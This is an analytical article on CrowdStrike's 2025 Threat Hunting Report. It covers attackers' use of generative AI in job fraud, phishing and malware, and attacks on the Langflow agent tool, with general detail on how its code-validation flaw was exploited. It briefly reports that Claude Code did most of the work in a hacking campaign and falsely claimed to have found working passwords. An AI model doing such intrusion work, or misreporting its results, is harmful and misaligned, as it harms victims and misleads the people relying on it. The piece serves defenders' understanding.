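# CrowdStrike's 2025 Threat Hunting Report on attackers using and targeting AI

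## The report, its data and its terms

CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* is the American security company's annual study of computer break-ins, based on its own records. CrowdStrike released it on 4 August 2025 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, under the slogan "Adversaries Weaponize and Target AI at Scale". It covers 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. The company claimed that attackers were using generative AI to improve their operations, that several of them had broken into a tool for building AI agents, and that the spread of AI inside businesses had created a new attack surface (the points at which an attacker could try to get into an organisation's systems).

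CrowdStrike began in 2011 and sells a security product called Falcon by subscription. Customers install a small program, the sensor, on their computers and cloud servers. It records activity on each machine, blocks what it recognises as an attack and sends data back to the company. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2026), the yearly report that American public companies file with the securities regulator, lists 33 modules that customers can buy in addition to the sensor, including one for the security of AI systems.

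OverWatch, CrowdStrike's threat hunting team, searches customers' data for attackers that automatic blocking misses. Another team, CrowdStrike Intelligence, studies the groups behind the attacks and tells the hunters what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), OverWatch's systems process 7 trillion events a day and pick out about 14 million leads, from which the team sends customers some 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly a hundred a day.

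### Names and terms

CrowdStrike gives each group it follows a two-word name in capitals. The second word is an animal that stands for a country or a type of attacker: BEAR for Russia, PANDA for China, KITTEN for Iran, CHOLLIMA (a winged horse of Korean legend) for North Korea, SPIDER for criminals and JACKAL for hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, for instance, is the North Korean group that places workers in remote IT jobs under false identities. By mid-2025 the company had named more than 265 groups and was tracking more than 150 other clusters of activity that it did not yet understand well enough to name.

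Other companies use different names for these groups; OPERATOR PANDA, for example, is better known as Salt Typhoon. The names do not always match exactly, and *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive such groups' behaviour is, lists inconsistent naming among the threats to the validity of its results. A CrowdStrike name therefore reflects the company's judgement that certain intrusions belong together, and another firm may group them differently.

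Most of the report's statistics are based on interactive intrusions, also called "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions, in which a human operator works inside the victim's systems in real time. The intruder finds out which accounts and machines exist, copies passwords, moves from one computer to the next and changes method when something fails. Automated attacks, which run the same steps against every target, were left out of CrowdStrike's figures until the 2026 edition.

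Generative AI ("GenAI" in the report) means models that produce text, code, images, audio or video. CrowdStrike is referring to large language models, which write text, and diffusion models, which make images, audio and video. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, using tools and accounts it has been given. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. CrowdStrike does not define the agents it describes as targets. Its fullest description of "agentic AI" is in the recommendations, which urge security teams to adopt systems "capable of reasoning, adapting, and acting autonomously within defined guardrails".

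### The headline figures

OverWatch saw 27% more interactive intrusions than in the previous twelve months. In 81% of them, the intruders used no malware, the malicious software that antivirus programs look for. They logged in with stolen passwords, for example, and used the administrative tools already on the machine. Criminals accounted for 73% of the intrusions, state-linked groups for nearly all the rest, and hacktivists for 0.1%.

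AI takes up a small part of the report. Only one of the nine findings at the front, on FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, mentions it. The section on generative AI covers pages 14 to 19 of 53, and those six pages also include a checklist for employers and a description of how OverWatch uses AI in its own work. The catalogue of CrowdStrike's products and services, on pages 46 to 52, is one page longer than that section. Most of the report's other casework concerns ransomware gangs, stolen identities, break-ins to cloud services, Chinese espionage against telephone companies and newly discovered software flaws.

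CrowdStrike introduces the 73% criminal share of intrusions as "a noted increase in eCrime", but that share fell by 13 points. It was 86% in the *2024 Threat Hunting Report*, which introduced the figure with a very similar sentence. The number of criminal intrusions may still have risen. If CrowdStrike counted the same way in both years, the change can be estimated roughly by setting the 2023–24 total at 100, with 86 criminal intrusions and 14 state-linked ones. A 27% rise brings the total to 127, of which about 93 (73.4%) are criminal and about 34 (26.5%) are state-linked. Criminal intrusions would then have grown by about 8%, while state-linked ones would have more than doubled.

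Two of the sector figures fit this result. State-linked intrusions against governments rose by 185%, which CrowdStrike attributes to Russian groups spying on Ukrainian government bodies. Those against telecommunications companies rose by 130%, and most of that activity was Chinese. The year's large change was therefore in state activity, which the sentence about crime obscures.

### What the data can support

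OverWatch can count only what happens on the systems of CrowdStrike's customers, who are not a random sample of the world's organisations, so the mix of victims affects every figure. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws, makes the same point about incident statistics from Verizon and Mandiant, which the industry often quotes. It says their numbers depend on the population behind them because the two companies sample different kinds of events.

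A single company's view of attackers can be partial. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites earlier researchers who had full access to the paid intelligence feeds of two leading vendors and found that the feeds overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0% on tracked threat actors. If that is typical, a group's absence from CrowdStrike's report is weak evidence that the group was idle.

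Growth figures are also hard to interpret, because a count of intrusions can rise when attackers are busier, when CrowdStrike has more customers, when those customers have more to attack, or when the company gets better at looking. OverWatch, using data from CrowdStrike's own cloud security product, found 136% more cloud intrusions (break-ins to computing services that organisations rent over the internet) in the first half of 2025 than in the whole of 2024. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work against attackers, told the trade publication CRN that more organisations were moving to the cloud quickly and that attackers were keeping pace. That explanation is sensible, but it means that some of the increase may come from greater cloud use. A rate per customer or per cloud account would help to separate growth in cloud use from growth in attacker activity. CrowdStrike gives neither rate,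 and says only that it has "thousands" of customers.

The 81% figure for intrusions without malware also needs careful reading, because the sensor stops many attacks before a human intruder gets to work, and these are never counted. In the 2024 edition, CrowdStrike described blocking PRIMITIVE BEAR, a Russian group that had tried to get in with targeted emails and a doctored USB stick. Since the sensor has already removed much of the malware, many of the remaining intrusions will naturally be free of it. The figure describes what intruders do once they get past the first line of defence on machines that run Falcon, not cyberattacks in general.

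Most of the report's figures are percentages without totals. A 40% rise could be from 10 to 14 or from 1,000 to 1,400, and outsiders don't have the data to recompute it. The 2026 edition is somewhat better because its charts have numbered axes, so readers can at least estimate the counts.

CrowdStrike compiled the report's figures and also sells many of the defences that the report recommends. In the case studies, it often explains which Falcon module would have stopped the attack. The company's *Black Hat USA 2025 News Center* (2025) lists the report under "Key Announcements & Product Innovations", next to a new product feature for securing AI agents. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that feature on 5 August, one day after the report. In the announcement, its chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, called AI agents "superhuman identities". Meyers had used almost the same phrase the day before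 to explain why agents were high-value targets. The company also uses its threat statistics to sell against competitors. In the *Form 10-K*, it cites a later figure, 82% of detections without malware, and concludes that customers who rely on malware-focused products will remain vulnerable.

CrowdStrike's commercial motive does not make its numbers false. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), which examines whether such intelligence is worth its price, finds that vendors dominate research in the field and may choose favourable outcomes or metrics. It treats this conflict of interest as a reason to scrutinise the data carefully, not to discard it. That seems right for CrowdStrike's report too. The commercial motive affects the choice of headlines and the predictions most, and the reports of particular break-ins less.

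Few others can observe particular break-ins as CrowdStrike does. It monitors many organisations at once, often while the intruder is still active, and its staff respond to incidents on site. Academic researchers rarely get that kind of access, and victims seldom publish what happened to them. In December 2024, for instance, attackers began exploiting an unknown flaw in Cleo's file-transfer software. CrowdStrike says OverWatch detected the attacks on 7 December and notified affected customers within ten minutes. Cleo disclosed the flaw on 13 December. Public reports from companies in this position help defenders. In the case-control study, reports and advisories from the large vendors and incident-response firms, including CrowdStrike, added 29.6 percentage points to the coverage defenders got from the seven other classes of public source together.

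The report's strongest material is its dated incidents, in which CrowdStrike names the flaw and lists what the intruders did. The growth rates are weaker because many things besides attackers' behaviour can affect them.

### The report and its press release

Many people learned of the findings through the press release of 4 August, which differs in emphasis from the report. Three of the release's five highlights are about AI, and they come first. The two documents also differ on a factual point about China and the cloud.

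CrowdStrike states four times in the full report that cloud intrusions by suspected China-linked groups rose by 40% over twelve months. In the release, CrowdStrike (2025) instead presented the 40% as a share of the total rise, writing that cloud intrusions had risen 136%, "with China-linked adversaries responsible for 40% of increased activity".

For example, suppose there were 100 cloud intrusions in an earlier period, 20 of them by China-linked groups, and the total then rose by 136%, to 236.

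| Claim | China-linked, before | China-linked, after | Their growth | Their part of the 136 extra intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked intrusions rose by 40% | 20 | 28 | 40% | 8, or about 6% |
| China-linked groups caused 40% of the rise | 20 | 74 | 270% | 54, or about 40% |

In the report's version, attackers other than Chinese groups account for nearly all of the surge in cloud intrusions. In the release's version, Chinese groups are the biggest factor. A different starting number for Chinese intrusions would not reconcile the two. If total intrusions rose from 100 to 236, a 40% rise in Chinese activity could account for 40% of the 136 extra intrusions only if Chinese groups had started with 136, which is more than the starting total.

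The real figures cover different periods. The 136% compares six months of 2025 with all of 2024, while the 40% compares one twelve-month period with the one before, so they can't be used to calculate a Chinese share of the rise. Most likely, someone merged two separate statistics while shortening the text. CrowdStrike (2025) gives the 40% figure correctly in its blog post on the report, as a "40% year-over-year increase".

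CRN's *Five Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) still repeated the mistake. It said China-linked attackers were believed to be behind 40% of the increase in cloud threats and attributed this claim to the report, where it does not appear. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) accurately described the finding as a 40% increase in Chinese activity.

Journalists also introduced errors, so the full report is the only safe source for CrowdStrike's findings. CrowdStrike described one attack in which SCATTERED SPIDER, a criminal group, went from first access to ransomware in about 24 hours, compared with an average of 35.5 hours in 2024. CRN presented this as a comparison with the group's previous fastest attack, which would be a much more striking result. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud breaches and identity hacks explode in CrowdStrike’s latest threat report* (2025) attributed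 73% of intrusions to criminals and state-backed groups together, but CrowdStrike had attributed that share to criminals alone.

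## How attackers used generative AI

People call an attack "AI-enabled" for several reasons, and the cases in CrowdStrike's report fall into four kinds:

- Investigators see AI in use during the incident itself, for instance when a chatbot answers messages on a laptop they are examining.
- Analysts infer from the style of a group's work that it probably uses AI, without being able to say in which attacks.
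- Another company reports the use. OpenAI, for example, can see what people type into ChatGPT.
- Malware contains an AI component, which reveals nothing about how its authors wrote it.

Only direct observation can show that attackers used AI in a particular break-in. Most of CrowdStrike's direct observations concern FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which it calls "the most GenAI-proficient adversary".

### The North Korean job scheme

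The impostors whom FAMOUS CHOLLIMA places in remote jobs do real programming work and pass their wages to the North Korean state, which is under heavy financial sanctions. *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), a study by Okta, which sells login software, describes the "facilitators" in Western countries who make this possible. They provide a local address and sometimes real identity documents. They take delivery of the employer's laptop, keep it running alongside others in a "laptop farm", and install software that lets the worker control it from abroad. In a few cases, the workers have also used their access for espionage or extortion.

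CrowdStrike's own evidence for the application stage is weak. Email addresses that it ties to the group's false identities appeared in a leaked user list for cutout.pro, an AI photo editor. CrowdStrike thinks it plausible that the operatives altered pictures for profiles or identity documents, but having accounts there doesn't show what they edited.

The rest of the evidence on job applications comes from AI companies. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a study of how state-backed groups used its Gemini chatbot, describes a North Korean group that drafted cover letters, looked up average salaries and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. Google judged a link to the scheme likely, but noted that many of these questions would be normal for any job seeker. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) reports more organised use. The company banned ChatGPT accounts whose owners had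 tried to generate résumés automatically from job descriptions, lists of skills and invented personas, and asked how to build tools for tracking applications.

CrowdStrike has better evidence on the use of AI in job interviews. While responding to customers' incidents, its staff saw operatives search for terms related to real-time face swapping and AI webcam problems. The operatives downloaded a face-swapping program, Hacksider, from the code-sharing site GitHub and paid for a premium subscription through PayPal. Such a program replaces a person's face during a video call, which could let one operative interview several times for the same job under different names.

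CrowdStrike does not describe an interview in which anyone caught a deepfake, and its confidence that operatives use them varies within the report. It writes in the introduction that they "reportedly" use deepfakes in interviews, and in the section on AI that they "very likely" do. Okta mentions recordings of interviews in which strongly suspected North Korean personas used real-time deepfakes. CrowdStrike relies on OpenAI for evidence that operatives use AI to help with their answers. Users OpenAI banned had sought responses to live interview questions and solutions to coding tests.

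CrowdStrike again has direct evidence of what the operatives do once they have a job. In incidents it investigated, they used AI to draft and translate work emails, and chatbots to answer emails and instant messages. It also names Microsoft Copilot and VSCodium as their AI code assistants, although VSCodium is a code editor to which a user can add an assistant. CrowdStrike acknowledges that ordinary employees may use AI in much the same way, but these operatives are not fluent in English and probably hold three or four jobs at once, so they could hardly manage without it.

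CrowdStrike sometimes states other companies' findings more firmly than they did. Citing Okta, it writes that industry sources have "seen" operatives manage several jobs through AI-enhanced chat software. Okta's researchers could see which services the facilitators logged in to, but nothing beyond the login page, so they inferred the likely uses from what each service offers. CrowdStrike also cites OpenAI as indicating that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA used OpenAI's models. OpenAI had written that the users' behaviour was consistent with North Korean schemes, but that it could not determine their locations or nationalities, or assess whether the operations succeeded.

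Even with these reservations, there is good evidence that the group uses AI at all three stages. It is much harder to say how many of its placements depended on AI.

### What the figure of 320 counts

CrowdStrike says in its section on the group that OverWatch investigated more than 320 incidents in which operatives fraudulently obtained jobs. It does not say there that investigators found AI in every incident. But in the list of findings at the front of the report, it says the group infiltrated over 320 companies "by leveraging GenAI at every stage of the hiring and employment process". That list also counts companies rather than incidents, and the two numbers can differ because one company can hire more than one impostor.

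CrowdStrike went further in its press release, writing that the group had used generative AI "to automate every phase" of its programme. Gerut's (2025) Fortune article, *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, made a similar claim in its headline: "gen AI weaponized at every stage". CrowdStrike had been more careful earlier in the year. In an infographic hosted by the IT company Presidio (2025), it listed 304 FAMOUS CHOLLIMA incidents in 2024 and wrote that "some used genAI" to produce fake résumés and LinkedIn profiles.

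The 220% rise to 320 cases implies about 100 cases in the twelve months to June 2024. In February 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that 40% of the 304 incidents in 2024, or about 122, had involved insider operations, an overlapping count that helps to date the increase.

The second half of 2024 falls in both periods. It had at most 122 cases, the total for the whole year, so at least 198 of the 320 must fall in the first half of 2025. The twelve months to June 2024 had 100 cases, so the first half of 2024 had at most 100 and the second half had at least 22. That leaves at most 298 for the first half of 2025. If CrowdStrike counted the same way in both publications, the group's pace in the first half of 2025 was at least three times the 2024 average of 61 cases per half-year.

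Part of this steep increase may come from investigators getting better at spotting impostors. The increase continued. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) states that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity doubled in 2025. For the year to June 2026, CrowdStrike attributed 55% of all state-linked intrusions to the group.

CrowdStrike probably saw only part of the scheme. Okta cites an Arizona laptop farm, exposed in May 2024, whose operators allegedly helped place more than 300 people in American technical jobs. That farm's alleged placements alone come close to CrowdStrike's count for a year, although the periods differ. A North Carolina indictment concerned jobs at 64 organisations. Google put the total at thousands of workers and hundreds of affected companies in the United States.

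Other companies also saw the scheme spread. *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025) reported more active operations in Europe. Okta later tracked more than 130 identities and found that only half of the targets were technology companies and 27% were outside the United States, according to *North Korea Remote Worker Scam Goes Global, Expands Target Industries* (Security Boulevard, 2025).

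The best independent support for CrowdStrike's claims about AI use came three weeks after its report, from the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies in the United States. OECD's *North Korean IT Workers Use AI for Fraudulent Remote Employment* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, mentions the use of ChatGPT answers and altered faces in interviews, and reports that 39 people were arrested or charged. None of these sources gives the share of placements that depended on AI.

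CrowdStrike advises employers to check identities and online profiles thoroughly, and to test during live interviews whether the face on screen is real. After hiring, they should look for disguised locations, USB devices that allow remote control, and signs that one person is translating everything or running several accounts.

### The other named cases

CrowdStrike names three other groups and two pieces of malware as examples of attackers using generative AI. Other security companies had already analysed the malware in detail. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) analyses FunkLocker, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment. Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play* describes a program that steals cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases from photos on a phone.

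| Case | Press release | Full report | Original source | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARMING KITTEN (Iran) | "deployed LLM-crafted phishing lures" | "likely adopted AI" for phishing text | Message analysis by CrowdStrike and unnamed industry reports | Inferred |
| EMBER BEAR (Russia) | "used GenAI to amplify pro-Russia narratives" | A military unit linked to the group "reportedly financed" a propagandist's AI infrastructure | None given | Reported, about another person |
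| RENAISSANCE SPIDER (criminal) | Not mentioned | A chatbot's reply left in a Ukrainian lure | CrowdStrike | Seen in the attack |
| FunkLocker | "GenAI-built malware" | "reportedly created using" the chatbot WormGPT | Check Point Research: "likely AI-assisted" | Inferred |
| SparkCat | "GenAI-built malware" | AI text recognition selects images to steal | Kaspersky: text recognition inside the program | AI component only |

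CHARMING KITTEN sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, to European and American organisations throughout 2024. CrowdStrike inferred the use of AI from the structure of the messages and from reports by other companies, which it does not name. Google's findings on APT42, an Iranian group that many researchers regard as overlapping with CHARMING KITTEN, fit the claim. APT42 accounted for over 30% of Gemini use by Iranian state-backed hackers. It asked Gemini for text on cybersecurity themes, material tailored to an American defence organisation and translations into fluent English. Google saw these requests but not the emails that targets received, so the release should have kept the word "likely".

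The evidence that EMBER BEAR used generative AI is weaker. Others have attributed the group's operations to Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. CrowdStrike writes that this unit reportedly paid for the AI infrastructure of John Mark Dougan, a pro-Russian propagandist who mass-produces websites and other media. If it did, Dougan was the person using generative AI. The release doesn't mention him and attributes the AI use to the hacking group.

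The best-documented and most trivial of these cases is RENAISSANCE SPIDER's use of AI to translate a lure into Ukrainian. The group used "ClickFix" lures, fake verification pages that persuade visitors to run a harmful command on their own computers. Its lures of October 2024 and March 2025 looked the same except for the new Ukrainian translation. The words "Of course! Here’s the translation of your request in Ukrainian" appeared before the translated sentence, which is direct proof of AI use. Someone had evidently copied a chatbot's whole reply without reading it.

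The evidence that FunkLocker was built with AI is stronger. Check Point Research noticed that the group behind it, FunkSec, wrote very basic English in its messages but flawless English in its code comments. The group also mentioned AI assistance and released its own chatbot for malicious work. Check Point concluded that an inexperienced author, probably in Algeria, had used AI to produce new versions within days. FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, but Check Point doubted the group's success because some of the data it leaked came from older hacktivist leaks.

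Check Point did not mention WormGPT, a chatbot sold without the usual safety limits. CrowdStrike provided firmer evidence linking FunkLocker to WormGPT in 2026. It found that FunkLocker and another ransomware program, RALord, shared encryption flaws specific to templates that WormGPT generates. These flaws support the claim that AI helped write FunkLocker and suggest that its author could not correct the AI's mistakes.

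SparkCat belongs in a separate category because Kaspersky gives no indication that AI wrote any of it. Kaspersky found the program in apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, and people had downloaded the ones in Google's store more than 242,000 times. Once a user grants access to the photo gallery, the program reads the text in each picture with a module built on Google's machine-learning library and sends promising pictures to the attackers.

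SparkCat's text recognition module is also not generative AI by CrowdStrike's definition, because it reads existing text and creates nothing new. The full report lists SparkCat among malware that uses generative AI but describes only its text recognition. CrowdStrike then presented SparkCat in the press release as proof that "GenAI-built malware" was already in operation. In early 2026, the company described it more accurately, as an example of attackers using AI for something other than creating content.

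### "Enhances" rather than replaces

The AI section ends with a more restrained outlook than the slogan on the release. CrowdStrike argues that generative AI enhances attackers' operations "rather than replacing existing attack methodologies", and it expects no decisive benefit for either attack or defence. It expects sophisticated users to keep their advantage, partly because AI-generated code "still requires significant human expertise to be effective". Google reached a similar view in January 2025, when it found productivity gains but no new capabilities and called AI "not yet the game-changer" that some people portrayed it to be.

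Later statistics are less useful for testing this than they look. In February 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged by 89% in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reported that such attacks had nearly doubled. But the underlying summary counts attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", meaning groups that use AI. If such a group carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, its activity rose by 89% even if it used a chatbot in only five of them. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, one of these groups, doubled its activity in 2025, so it may account for a good part of the rise. The figure shows that groups that use AI carried out more attacks, but not that AI caused the increase.

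Later evidence fits the claim about expertise less well. Within weeks of the report, Anthropic warned that AI-assisted coding was reducing the technical skill that cybercrime requires. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case of "no-code malware", in which a seller offered AI-generated ransomware to other criminals. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) covered another of Anthropic's cases, in which a hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to extort at least 17 companies. The tool helped the hacker break into networks, choose which data to take and write the demands.

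By 2026, CrowdStrike had adjusted its position. It wrote that AI "elevates the capability floor", meaning that less skilled attackers could now produce fairly robust scripts that handle errors and sometimes evade detection. The need for "significant human expertise" was clearly smaller than the 2025 report had suggested, though skilled attackers could still be ahead. CrowdStrike still judged FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's use of AI the most advanced. The group had created entire fake companies, with AI-generated websites, GitHub accounts and email systems, and had also attacked developers through AI coding environments.

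New kinds of malware further suggest that AI does more than enhance existing methods. In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. One example from that year is LAMEHUG, a program used by the Russian group FANCY BEAR. According to CrowdStrike, it relies on a language model to automate reconnaissance and document collection. Generative AI is a working part of LAMEHUG, which was not the case with SparkCat. By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

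In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The AI mostly used ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, and it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

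That campaign used familiar methods, as CrowdStrike had predicted, but software did most of the work that human operators used to do. CrowdStrike's thesis about methods has held up fairly well, though it gave little warning of how much work attackers would soon be able to hand over to software.

The evidence on whether AI favours attackers or defenders remains mixed. For flaws with a public demonstration of how to attack them, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten this time further, but acknowledges that the pattern began before advanced AI was common in research on such flaws.

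CrowdStrike also uses AI defensively, to sort and rank activity that OverWatch could not review by hand. Human hunters decide which leads need further investigation.

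## Attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents

CrowdStrike's evidence that attackers target AI tools comes from one case. In April 2025, the company saw several attackers exploit a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool with a visual interface for building AI agents and workflows. The report's four short paragraphs on the subject don't identify the attackers or victims or give the number of either.

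### What a Langflow server holds

A Langflow user builds an agent by connecting components on a screen. One component might send text to a language model, while another searches a company database. Each component runs Python code that the user can edit.

A Langflow server needs access to every system its agents use, so it usually stores the keys. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the cloud security company Sysdig's study of later attacks, lists keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, credentials for Amazon's cloud, and database connections. Anyone who steals a model key can run the model at the owner's expense, and stolen cloud credentials may give access to whatever else the owner keeps there.

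Many of these servers are also easy to reach. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026) point out in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that Langflow lets people share their agents with outside users, which makes owners more likely to put the server on the open internet. The three work for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which software flaws attackers exploit.

### The missing login

The flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-3248, affected a function that checks whether a piece of code is valid. Langflow let anyone use this function without logging in. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes how researchers at Horizon3.ai, a security-testing company, noticed the problem within minutes of looking at the source code.

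The check was not supposed to run the code it received. It processed only function definitions, and defining a function doesn't normally run it. But Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately, so an attacker could put instructions there that the server would run, and use them to take over the server.

Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* explains that Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a valid login before the server accepts any code. Logged-in users can still run code on the server, because Langflow allows this by design. Langflow also has no sandbox, a sealed-off environment that would limit what the code can do, so the login is the only barrier to an attacker on the internet. For this reason, Sunkavally doubted four earlier reports of critical Langflow flaws, which seemed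 to assume that the attacker already had a password or that the owner had switched logins off.

The attackers did not have to trick a language model. The same mistake would be just as serious in any web application that runs its users' code.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Horizon3.ai reports the flaw to Langflow |
| 5 March | Langflow's developers correct the source code |
| 31 March | Langflow releases the fixed version, 1.3.0 |
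| 7 April | The flaw appears in the public catalogue |
| 9 April | A third party publishes a working exploit, and Horizon3.ai publishes its account |
| 12 April | VulnCheck adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws |
| April, no day given | CrowdStrike sees several attackers exploiting it |
| 5 May | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds it to the government's list of exploited flaws |
| June | Trend Micro describes the Flodrix campaign |

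The fixed version came out before April, so any server that attackers entered through this flaw in April was running outdated software. When CISA listed the flaw in May, nobody had published details of the attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Recent Langflow Vulnerability Exploited by Flodrix Botnet*. Trend Micro described one campaign in June. CrowdStrike's August account was brief and late, but it showed a wider range of activity.

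Estimates of the number of servers at risk are rough. In April, Sunkavally cited more than 500 Langflow servers visible on Censys, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. By June, SecurityWeek found more than 1,600 on Censys. Recorded Future's *Langflow* gives 1,050 from Shodan, a similar search engine. Not all of these servers were vulnerable. Anyone who installed Langflow after March would normally have received the fixed version, so the increase on Censys may not mean that more servers were vulnerable.

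GreyNoise, which monitors scanning across the internet, saw attempts to exploit the flaw from more than 370 IP addresses over about a month ending in mid-June. The count includes addresses whether or not their attempts succeeded, and one attacker can use many addresses.

### What the attackers did next

CrowdStrike reports that the attackers kept their access by opening connections back to their own machines, changing the settings for remote login and scheduling tasks to run later. They also copied the server's password files and looked for cloud credentials. Some installed XMRig, which mines cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware, or VShell, which lets an attacker control a machine remotely. Others used Cerber, a ransomware program.

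In the campaign Trend Micro investigated, the attackers first collected the addresses of exposed Langflow servers, possibly from a search engine such as Shodan. They broke in with a publicly available exploit, examined each server and installed Flodrix. This program adds the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that the operators can use to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

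### Were they after AI?

CrowdStrike concluded that attackers see AI tools as "integrated infrastructure rather than peripheral applications", meaning that they choose these tools for their connections to the rest of an organisation. Alternatively, the attacks may have been opportunistic. Attackers may scan the internet for any server with a known flaw, and in April 2025 Langflow was one more program to add to the scan.

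Most of what the attackers installed fits opportunism better. A cryptocurrency miner needs only a processor, and a botnet needs little more than an internet connection. Nothing about the Flodrix malware was specific to AI. The attackers had prepared versions of it for several types of processor, and Trend Micro identified it as a descendant of LeetHozer, an existing botnet program.

The theft of cloud credentials fits both explanations, because many ordinary web servers hold them too. The Flodrix attackers also ran commands that can reveal keys, and Trend Micro thought they were probably looking for high-value servers to attack later. But that search would make sense on any kind of server.

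CrowdStrike doesn't report that attackers stole model keys, tampered with the agents, or used Langflow's connections to reach company data, any of which would have been better evidence for its view. Its observations show that attackers used an AI tool to get in, but not that they chose it because of its role in AI. An exploit was freely available and lists of exposed servers were easy to obtain, so opportunism was the simpler explanation in 2025.

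CrowdStrike confused the matter further in its blog post on the report, writing that attackers were "using AI to gain unauthenticated access" and listing persistence, stolen credentials, malware and ransomware. These details come from the Langflow case, in which AI software was the target rather than the attackers' tool. Two sentences later, CrowdStrike correctly described attackers exploiting flaws in AI software. The full report gives no indication that the Langflow attackers used AI.

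### The second flaw, attacked within a day

On 17 March 2026, Langflow disclosed CVE-2026-33017, another flaw that let anyone run code on a server without logging in. It affected a function that Langflow had left open so that outside users could run public workflows. The function also accepted new code from those users and ran it without a sandbox.

Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours of the disclosure and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after it. Nobody had yet published an exploit, so the attackers evidently built their own from the description of the flaw. Over 48 hours, Sysdig saw attacks from six addresses. Four sent identical test requests, probably for one operator. The other two shared a control server, which also suggests a single operator. The attackers using those two addresses looked through password files, copied the server's settings, where Langflow usually keeps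 its keys, and searched for databases.

Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo thought the speed pointed to a deliberate interest in AI. In SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*, he said it suggested "coordination, not opportunism". But speed is weak evidence for this. Sysdig itself cites figures showing that by 2023, attackers already had working exploits within 24 hours for 44% of the flaws they exploited across all kinds of software. The Langflow attack also takes only a single request, so it is easy to add to an automated scan.

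The thefts are more informative because these attackers looked for credentials immediately. But they were searching decoys, which show what attackers try to take but not what real victims lost. Looking for keys in a server's settings is also a common step after breaking into any web application.

### Stronger evidence of interest in AI

The best evidence for CrowdStrike's inference came in May 2026. *NATS-as-C2* (Clark, 2026) traced about ten hours of activity by one operator, who began with LMDeploy, a program that runs language models, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to them. After about five hours, the operator turned to Langflow, used CVE-2026-33017 to steal Amazon cloud keys, and began testing them nine minutes later.

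The operator then tried to use the stolen keys to run models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. The operator's own software, KeyHunter, could also check whether stolen keys for AI providers still worked. Since the operator attacked three AI programs in a row and then tried to run models, the operator probably wasn't scanning at random. But the operator wanted to steal more than AI access, as KeyHunter also searched code-sharing websites for many other kinds of credentials, including keys for payment services.

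Reiter and colleagues observed both kinds of attacker on VulnCheck's decoys. One installed a program to collect credentials and ran it for about 20 seconds. Another entered through the old 2025 flaw, mined cryptocurrency, switched off the server's activity log and began scanning for more targets. Both seemed to want money, but only the first had an obvious use for the data stored on a Langflow server.

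VulnCheck knew of only one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and had added 11 more by mid-August. One was CVE-2025-34291, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* (2026) found under attack from 23 January. Some of the increase may reflect closer attention, since VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys that year, but attackers kept returning to the tool. SecurityWeek reported more than 360 attempts to exploit another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on VulnCheck's decoys. The attackers were looking for secret keys and remote access.

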